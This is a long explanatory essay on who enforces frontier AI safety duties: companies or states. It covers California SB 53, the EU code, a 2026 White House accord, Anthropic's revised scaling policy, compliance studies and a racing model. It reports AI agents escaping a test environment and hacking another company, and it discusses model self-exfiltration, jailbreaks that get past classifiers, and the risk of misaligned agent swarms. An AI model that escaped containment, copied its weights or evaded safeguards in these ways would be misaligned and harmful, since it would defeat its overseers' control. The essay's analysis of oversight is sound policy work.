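# Enforcing AI safety duties: companies, state regulators and fixed legal deadlines

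## What the duties are and what enforcing them involves

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 these companies have publicly promised, in writing, to check their models for severe dangers and to act on what they find. The European Union and three American states have since written many of those promises into law. Promises and laws change little unless someone enforces them, and people disagree about whether that should be the company, through its own staff, committees and board, or the state, through regulators, prosecutors and courts.

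Lawmakers usually identify these developers by computing power and money. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Europe's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff).

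The duties mainly target catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law also limits the kinds of incident that count: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives one patient dangerous medical advice falls outside the definition. The European list is somewhat wider and includes harmful manipulation.

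### The duties

The core duties are much the same from one set of rules to another. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper by the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine sets: six American state bills, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the pledges that companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, developers assess their models for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, and publish a document explaining how they do so.

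That document is the safety framework, and most of the other duties depend on it. Frameworks consist largely of conditional commitments. For example, a developer might commit to tightening its security, restricting what users can do and monitoring them in real time if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly this example. Under SB 53, a large developer must write a framework, publish it, follow it and review it at least once a year. The statute lists ten subjects for the framework to address, including danger thresholds, mitigations and the risks of using a model inside the company, but the developer decides where each threshold lies.

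A large developer continues to assess risks after it writes its framework. With each new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Normally every three months, it also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that it uses internally.

Securing the model mostly means guarding its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, because anyone who steals a copy of them has the model. The European code also requires signatories to defend against "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the company.

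Developers must also report safety incidents. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. New York allows 72 hours. The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. In California, a theft of model weights that injures nobody is not in itself a critical incident, but a signatory of the European code must report such a theft within five days.

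Employees who raise concerns are worth protecting because they often see a breach long before outsiders do. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against risk staff who report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. It also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. New York's legislators removed similar protections from their first draft, which CSIS regards as a missed opportunity.

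The agreement does not extend to the last duty, accepting outside checks. Californian legislators added compulsory third-party evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York legislators also removed it from their bill, after fierce opposition, and both states now ask developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept the obligation. The European code calls for independent evaluators but excuses a developer that cannot find qualified ones, or whose new model closely resembles one already deemed safe enough.

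### Five tasks

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides regulating frontier AI into three parts: setting standards, letting regulators see what developers are doing, and securing compliance. A finer division is more useful here, because compliance involves several jobs that different people can do. Someone writes the rule, someone detects that a developer may have broken it, and someone judges whether it was a breach. Someone then imposes a sanction, such as a fine, a dismissal or the loss of permission to sell. Someone also has to correct the breach, so that the danger the rule was meant to prevent does not remain.

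Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help with biological weapons. The test takes three weeks. A competitor is about to launch, and the developer releases its model without testing it.

The company's own safety team wrote the rule in this case, but an industry standards body or a legislature could have written the same one. A compliance officer might notice the gap in the release checklist. An embedded evaluator (an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's) might also notice it, or a regulator might ask for the test results and receive nothing.

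Judging whether the company broke its promise can mean deciding whether the promise applied at all. The company may argue that it did not, because the release was a minor update to a model it had already tested. An internal committee, an external auditor or a court could each rule on that argument, and some would probably be more inclined to accept it than others.

If the ruling goes against the company, the board can cut the responsible executive's bonus, the auditor can refuse to certify the company, or a court can fine it. None of these penalties gets the model tested, and a developer can pay its fine while millions of people keep using an untested model. Someone therefore also needs the power to correct the violation. This could be a safety chief with the authority to withdraw the model, an auditor whose contract includes the right to demand the test, or a judge who can order it.

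Each of the five tasks could go to any of three holders, which gives 243 possible arrangements, even before counting those in which two bodies share a task. The choice between company and state therefore has to be made separately for each task. A company may know best how to design a test for biological risk and still be the wrong body to decide whether it was entitled to skip that test.

In a real dispute in September 2026, different parties carried out these tasks. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May, OpenAI had published a framework committing it to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories of danger, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6,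 GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older framework of its own, which, according to the Midas Project, has no assessment for loss of control.

So OpenAI wrote the rule, and a nonprofit without legal powers says it detected the breach. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI broke the rule, and only California's Attorney General may bring the case. The clause in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of at most $1 million per violation but does not mention correcting the violation.

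The table shows who is typically responsible for each task under three kinds of regime. A voluntary pledge has no legal force. A disclosure law, such as SB 53, requires developers to publish how they manage risk and to follow what they publish. Under a licensing regime, a developer needs the state's permission to release a model, and perhaps even to train one.

| Task | Voluntary pledge | Disclosure law | Licensing regime |
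|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Company | State names the subjects, company supplies the content | State, often building on industry standards |
| Detecting a breach | Company, plus outsiders so far as it publishes | Company reports, whistleblowers and watchdogs, with a state agency as reader | State, through applications, regular reports and inspections |
| Judging it | Company | Court | Licensing authority, usually before release |
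| Sanctioning it | Company, or bad publicity | Court, if the state sues | Licensing authority, by refusing or revoking the licence |
| Correcting it | Company | Mostly the company | Company, on the authority's conditions |

The practical difference in the last column is that a fine follows a breach, while a licence can stop an untested model from being released. That is why governments already use licences in aviation, drug manufacturing and banking. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve them for the riskiest AI work because they also worry about stifling innovation. They still thought self-regulation alone was unlikely to be enough, which is notable because the paper's contributors included people who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every contributor endorsed every claim.

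### Where a duty comes from and who enforces it

Even when a duty comes from the law, companies do much of the work of enforcing it. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the internal governance that will put their frameworks into practice, and the person who stops a premature release will ordinarily be someone at the company rather than a government official.

States can act on broken promises. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped a test environment in July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In the California Office of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about monitoring and secure testing, and failed to follow its own internal policies. The statutes on the complaint's cover page are general California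 laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not specific to AI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state has asked a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make the company give up profits from the practices at issue. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

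SB 53 mixes the two sources by making the company's own written promises legally binding. A cautious developer with a detailed framework therefore has many more ways to break the law than a developer with a vague one. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini. A developer can also loosen its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A framework must cover the ten compulsory subjects, but the law sets no minimum for how strict it must be.

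### From pledges to laws

The move from promises to statutes took about three years. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading developers, and in May 2024 sixteen developers at the Seoul summit agreed to publish safety frameworks. Companies kept their early commitments unevenly, according to a study that Bengio and colleagues cite. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and a code of practice on how to comply with it followed in 2025. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, to take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois became the third state with such a law, by the count in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Most of the bills that passed resembled what companies already did, CSIS observes.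 In June 2026 the federal government adopted only a voluntary scheme for seeing models before release. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on independent AI verifiers and auditors, which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes. Nine days later he ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations, as Kuang reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out the next steps toward mandatory standards.

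The legislation leaves two questions open. The first is whether the company, the state or some body between them should be responsible for each of the five tasks. The second is whether a legislature can sensibly write calendar dates into duties when the technology changes within months, or whether a duty should begin when something happens, such as a model reaching a set level of capability. One of the September laws gives California until January 1, 2029 to set up a register of AI auditors, while OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and its successor GPT-6 Astra within about two months of each other. Lawyers call this mismatch between the speed of law and the speed of technology the pacing problem.

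## Enforcement by the company itself

A developer can carry out all five enforcement tasks itself: write the rule, look for breaches, judge them, punish those responsible and put things right. The US federal government currently relies on developers to do so. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the signatories agreed to four layers of control: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

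The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, so the companies have to work out the details. Anthropic had already done much of this work in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and covers thresholds, sign-off, staff complaints and outside review. This safety framework is voluntary, and Anthropic keeps a separate document for complying with laws such as SB 53.

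### Internal controls

Under the first layer, companies monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Alignment here means whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended. The companies also promise to make sure their models do not hack into other systems.

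The conditional commitments in a safety framework put this into practice. For each one, the developer defines a capability threshold (an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection), tests its models for that ability, and applies the matching safeguards if a model has or might have it.

A model meets Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, for example, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. This has been hard to test. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now have enough biological knowledge to pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high, either. Anthropic supported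 a long trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and developers have more powerful models by the time such trials end.

Despite this doubt, Anthropic began applying the safeguards in May 2025. The main ones are classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards), exempts some trusted users from the classifiers, and protects the model's weights against theft.

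Anthropic has had even more trouble defining another threshold, which concerns the automation of AI research itself. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress. By "dramatically" it means double the normal rate, or two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so the rate has doubled when a single year brings an 81-fold gain. An 18-fold gain would fall well short.

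Anthropic must observe or expect this doubling relative to both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for much of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to bring further acceleration if it continues.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus on November 10, 2026, that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had written that it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the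 earlier one concerned a single model rather than the trend. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

The safeguards for this threshold are mostly plans for the company's own conduct. Anthropic intends to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by insiders, including AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. It has already met one of the goals it set itself, by building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its safeguards against biological weapons. By its own assessment, the method does at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the completion date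 as October 6, almost three months early.

### Who signs off, and who can stop a release

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers its models pose, its protections against them, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff experts draft it and colleagues criticize the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development or release can go ahead. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the case on misaligned models consists of eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claude, Anthropic's own AI, reviewed that assessment, and the report includes the review.

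The officer also approves relevant decisions to develop or release a model. Presumably either the officer or the chief executive can stop a release by refusing to approve it, although the policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, normally hear about a decision only after the officer and the chief executive have made it. Anthropic needs approval from the board and the Trust only when it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

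The officer also proposes changes to the policy, decides how to interpret it, and receives reports that the company has broken it. Suppose a developer organized like Anthropic skips its biological weapons test and calls the new model a minor update. The same person might have helped write the testing rule, decided that it did not apply, approved the release and received the complaint.

Anthropic has guarded against some of this. Staff can complain anonymously, and they can go to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. The company promises to investigate, to protect complainants from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, so they can object if the public version leaves out something important.

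But complaints achieve little if executives ignore them. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In company emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing, and the testing lacked appropriate security checks, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If these reports are accurate, OpenAI's staff detected the problem early enough, but the executives who could have corrected it did not act.

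### The internal team, the auditor and the board

The accord's other three layers check this process. The internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. In the case of the skipped test, its members would compare the release record with the framework, notice the missing result and have the test done. But they work for the management whose decisions they are checking. Anthropic promises a regular internal review of how it carries out its policy, but the policy does not specify who does the review or how often.

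An external auditor is less dependent on management, though the company still chooses and usually pays it. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. If a developer's biological weapons test is too easy but the developer runs it faithfully before every release, the auditor can truthfully report that the control is operating as intended.

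Anthropic uses two kinds of outside review. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but does not judge the results. Outside experts can also review a Risk Report's reasoning, including whether they agree with its conclusions and whether its redactions were justified. These experts must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve their selection. They publish their findings, leaving out only confidential information. Anthropic has to commission this expert review only if the trust asks for it, or if the report both covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and has redactions that leave the public unable to judge its conclusions.

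One such review has already revealed something the public could not have known. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration in AI progress at "less than a factor of 2", which is the threshold. The nonprofit evaluator METR read the unredacted version and calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97, Zinner reports. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the figure was to 2.

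The board committee receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that problems get fixed. Its main advantage is that the auditors report to it directly, since a chief executive who alone received their findings could withhold them. But Mascellino does not mention any power under the accord for the committee to approve or block a release. If the committee learns after a launch that the model was not tested, it can demand a test or press for the model's withdrawal, but people will already be using the model.

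### What the accord leaves out

The accord has no penalty for a company that breaks it and no public enforcer to detect violations. Trump called it "morally binding". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball points out that he did not name the Federal Trade Commission, the federal agency that normally pursues companies for deceiving consumers.

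Companies also do not have to publish what their auditors find. The findings go to the board committee, so an outsider cannot tell a company with four working layers from one whose auditor has reported problems for a year. The accord has no public enforcer, so the only outside pressure comes from investors, customers and journalists, who can punish a company's bad conduct only if they hear about it.

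State law may provide some of the missing enforcement. If a company included the four layers in the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could enforce them. The company could probably avoid this by keeping them in a separate voluntary document, as Anthropic does with its scaling policy, but a false public statement about them could still cause it legal trouble.

Some of the people who signed the accord regard it as incomplete. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a step toward a standard for self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.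 Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

### The case for leaving it to companies

When Trump defended the accord, he told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. This is one premise of a fuller argument for company enforcement, which runs roughly as follows:

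1. Companies know more about their models than anyone else does.
2. They can act within days, while agencies and courts take months or years.
3. They can revise a rule as soon as the science shows it to be wrong.
4. They will use these advantages to reduce risk, even when doing so is expensive.

The argument does not work without the fourth premise, but people who make the argument often leave it out. A company that knows about a danger and could act on it quickly may still prefer to release the model.

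The company does know more than outsiders. METR could calculate its 1.97 only because Anthropic had shown it the private figures, and METR could not pass on other material, including forecasts for future models, because Anthropic redacted it. But the company may still not know enough. In a filing on November 2, Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past recognized a significant acceleration in its own development only afterward. It also warned that, as Claude does more of the work, the company may lose sight of processes in ways that make them hard for any group of people to understand or control.

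People within a company also differ in what they know and how they judge risk. If the reports about OpenAI are right, some employees knew of the danger and the executives in charge did not take it seriously. Premise 1 is usually about what engineers know, but executives decide on releases, and they have a launch date to meet. An outside body with good access to the engineers might be better informed than the chief executive.

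Companies can act fast. A developer can tighten a classifier or withdraw a model without asking anyone, and OpenAI paused some of its work after its agents' breaches in 2026. But mainly the people running the models can act this quickly, and the checks on them are much slower. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, outside reviewers get 30 days to comment, and the procedural review happens about once a year. A developer can release several models in that time. A company that can act within days can also release a model within days, so premise 2 favors safety only if premise 4 holds.

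Rules in this field need frequent revision. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some of the changes were sensible. The company originally promised to assess its models comprehensively at least every three months, but found that this made teams rush through tests instead of designing better ones, so in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. A regulator that had written three months into a binding rule might have taken much longer to notice and correct the mistake.

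Other revisions are harder to judge. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable, but a company struggling to meet the standard would also have had a motive to make it, and outsiders cannot tell whether it led to the change or was found to justify it.

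### How well companies have kept their promises

Whether premise 4 holds depends partly on money and competitive pressure, but the record of past promises gives some evidence. Companies keep making new promises. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that by early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia were among the firms that had signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting in Scotland with King Charles III.

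In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring scheme to assess the 16 companies that had signed the eight commitments obtained by the Biden administration from 2023 onward. They relied only on what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

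A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights as promised. The company may still have protected them without saying so, since companies have good reasons not to describe their defenses in detail. The study therefore measures how far outsiders can confirm that companies kept their pledges, which is a lower bound on how far they actually kept them. But enforcement through reputation depends on what outsiders can confirm.

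A company can also keep a promise that was too weak to begin with. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or specified a level of capability at which they would pause development.

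These criteria are demanding, and an AI developer could fairly object that nobody yet knows how to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe in the way that engineers estimate the failure rate of a valve. It is harder to excuse the gap between 35% and 52%. Every practice that would have closed it was already in use at some competitor, so it cannot have been impossible. (The cost may of course have differed from company to company.)

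The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, covers conduct as well as documents. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D-. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than people. The institute has strong views and chose the experts, so the ranking is probably more informative than the letter grades. The top three companies also benefited from having published more, so this index too rewards disclosure.

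All three assessments date from 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before the accord. They suggest that self-enforcement varies a great deal between companies and is weakest where keeping a promise is expensive or hard for outsiders to see. But an average does not show what a company does when keeping a promise would delay or block its next model. The clearest evidence on that comes from Anthropic.

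### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first developer to publish a framework of this type. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards, and required higher levels for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. But the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. In a footnote to the second version, the company wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another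 developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic now divides its safeguards into those it plans to adopt whatever others do and more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". In return, it took on some new duties, including the Risk Reports, outside review in certain cases, and a public roadmap of safety goals. It describes the goals as targets rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress toward them.

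Anthropic gave three reasons:

- The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. It often could not tell whether a model had crossed one, and its own uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act.
- Governments had not stepped in. Anthropic had hoped that by the time models became really dangerous, states would be coordinating the response, but policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.
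- One company could not meet the highest requirements alone. A report by the research institute RAND had found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026).

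Anthropic also claims some successes for the old policy. It writes that the need to meet ASL-3 pushed it to build better classifiers, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Anthropic could have formally kept the commitment to pause by defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but it decided that this would go against the policy's purpose.

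The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that safety commitments from any AI developer are worthless, and asked why any other company should make such a promise if Anthropic could not.

Part of the dispute is about what Anthropic had promised. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defender of the change conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. (Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens.) A critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way, and had encouraged him to hold the company to it. The formal policy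 had always allowed amendments, but if the critic's account is right, employees were using it to give assurances that made sense only if the company would not amend the central promise when it became inconvenient.

One way to tell whether this was useful flexibility is to ask what changed before the company revised the rule. Revision is good practice if the company learned that a danger was smaller than it thought, or that another safeguard works better. If the rule had simply become harder to obey, the company loosened it just when it would have constrained what the company did.

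By that test, Anthropic's reasons are mixed, but they lean toward yielding. The ambiguity of the thresholds is a real scientific finding, but it does not support dropping the pause, because Anthropic already handled ambiguity by applying the safeguards when in doubt. The other two reasons concern the disadvantages of acting alone, and they may be good ones. A lone pause might achieve nothing, and a company that believes this should probably say so before a crisis, as Anthropic did. But a promise to pause is most valuable when competitors make it hard to keep. The old footnote at least made any loosening depend on what a particular competitor did, whereas version 3.0 dropped the general promise outright.

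The commitments that replaced it are narrower. Anthropic will delay development or release if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Neither commitment covers a close race against careless rivals, the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. In that case, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

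Less than nine months after the change, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research. The old policy might not have forced a pause, because it defined the threshold differently and left the highest safety levels largely undefined. But it would have required the company to show that its safeguards were adequate or stop, unless the company relied on one of the policy's exceptions. The new policy requires the company to carry out its plans and report on them. It also includes narrower promises to delay, but these apply only to models that have crossed the threshold, and the announcement did not identify any such model.

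None of the accord's four layers would have prevented this. The internal team and the auditor check whether a company follows its current rules, and Anthropic changed its rules through the proper procedure, which requires board approval. A board committee could have objected, but directors who accept that pausing alone would be futile have no reason to. Preventing the change would have required someone outside the company to hold Anthropic to its earlier promise and its competitors to the same one. Anthropic largely agrees, writing in its current policy that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

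## How much a company will spend on safety

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it expected that pausing alone would set the company back a great deal and achieve little. Smaller safety duties have a milder form of the same problem, because the developer bears the burden while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. A developer left to enforce its own duties will therefore tend to do less than the public would want.

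### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power (compute) and time that a developer gives up to reduce risk. Compute is listed separately because chips are scarce, and a chip running a safety experiment cannot also train the next model or serve paying customers.

Delaying a model's release may be a company's largest safety expense, but it does not appear in a safety budget. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's prospectus. If a month's delay cost Anthropic a tenth of that month's sales, a figure invented for illustration, it would lose about $560 million.

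Safety spending is hard to measure because a lot of work makes a model both safer and more useful. Training a model to follow instructions reliably prevents accidents and also makes the model easier to sell. A company that wants to look careful can count the whole project as safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want to limit the compute that developers spend on making models more capable, so they would count work with "any positive capabilities effects" as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that a strict definition will catch some harmless projects. They think a loose definition would be worse, because companies may "adjust or reframe their activities" to escape a limit.

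### One developer on its own

Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident and can lower that chance by spending on safety. If it spends s billion dollars, the chance falls to 0.1·e^(−s), so each extra billion removes about 63% of the remaining risk. An accident costs the developer L billion dollars. (All these numbers are invented.) The developer picks the s that minimizes its total expected cost:

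s + 0.1·e^(−s)·L

The company should keep spending on safety until the last dollar reduces expected losses by one dollar, which happens when 0.1·e^(−s)·L = 1. The best level of spending, s, is therefore ln(0.1·L). If that is negative, the company should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would reduce expected losses by less than a dollar.

In the table, the accident always does $100 billion of harm. Only the developer's share of it changes.

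| What the developer expects an accident to cost it | Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole harm: $100 billion | $2.3 billion | 1% | $1 billion |
| All its assets: $20 billion | $0.69 billion | 5% | $5 billion |
| All its assets, but only half the time: $10 billion | Nothing | 10% | $10 billion |

The second row shows the limited-assets problem, which lawyers and economists call the judgment-proof problem. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so it has no financial reason to care whether an accident does $20 billion of harm or $100 billion. It spends $1.6 billion less on safety than in the first row, and expected harm is $4 billion higher. In the third row, courts hold the company liable only half the time, perhaps because victims often cannot prove which developer's model helped an attacker. The first dollar spent on safety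 then reduces the company's expected liability by no more than a dollar, so it spends nothing.

The largest developers now have far more than $20 billion. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and could in principle pay for the accident in the example. But it also plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026), and Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. If an accident bankrupted the company, the victims might have to compete with its suppliers for its remaining assets.

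The harm could also be much larger than in the example. In September, Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. No developer would have enough cash to cover that, and smaller developers would run out much sooner.

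The model is crude because nobody knows the real chance of an accident or how much spending reduces it, and because some executives care about the victims themselves. Such executives would behave as if L were larger than their company's legal exposure, by an amount that probably depends on what their competitors are doing.

### What rivals add

The best-known model of this competition comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is also the chance that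 the world avoids disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures how much the team hates to lose.

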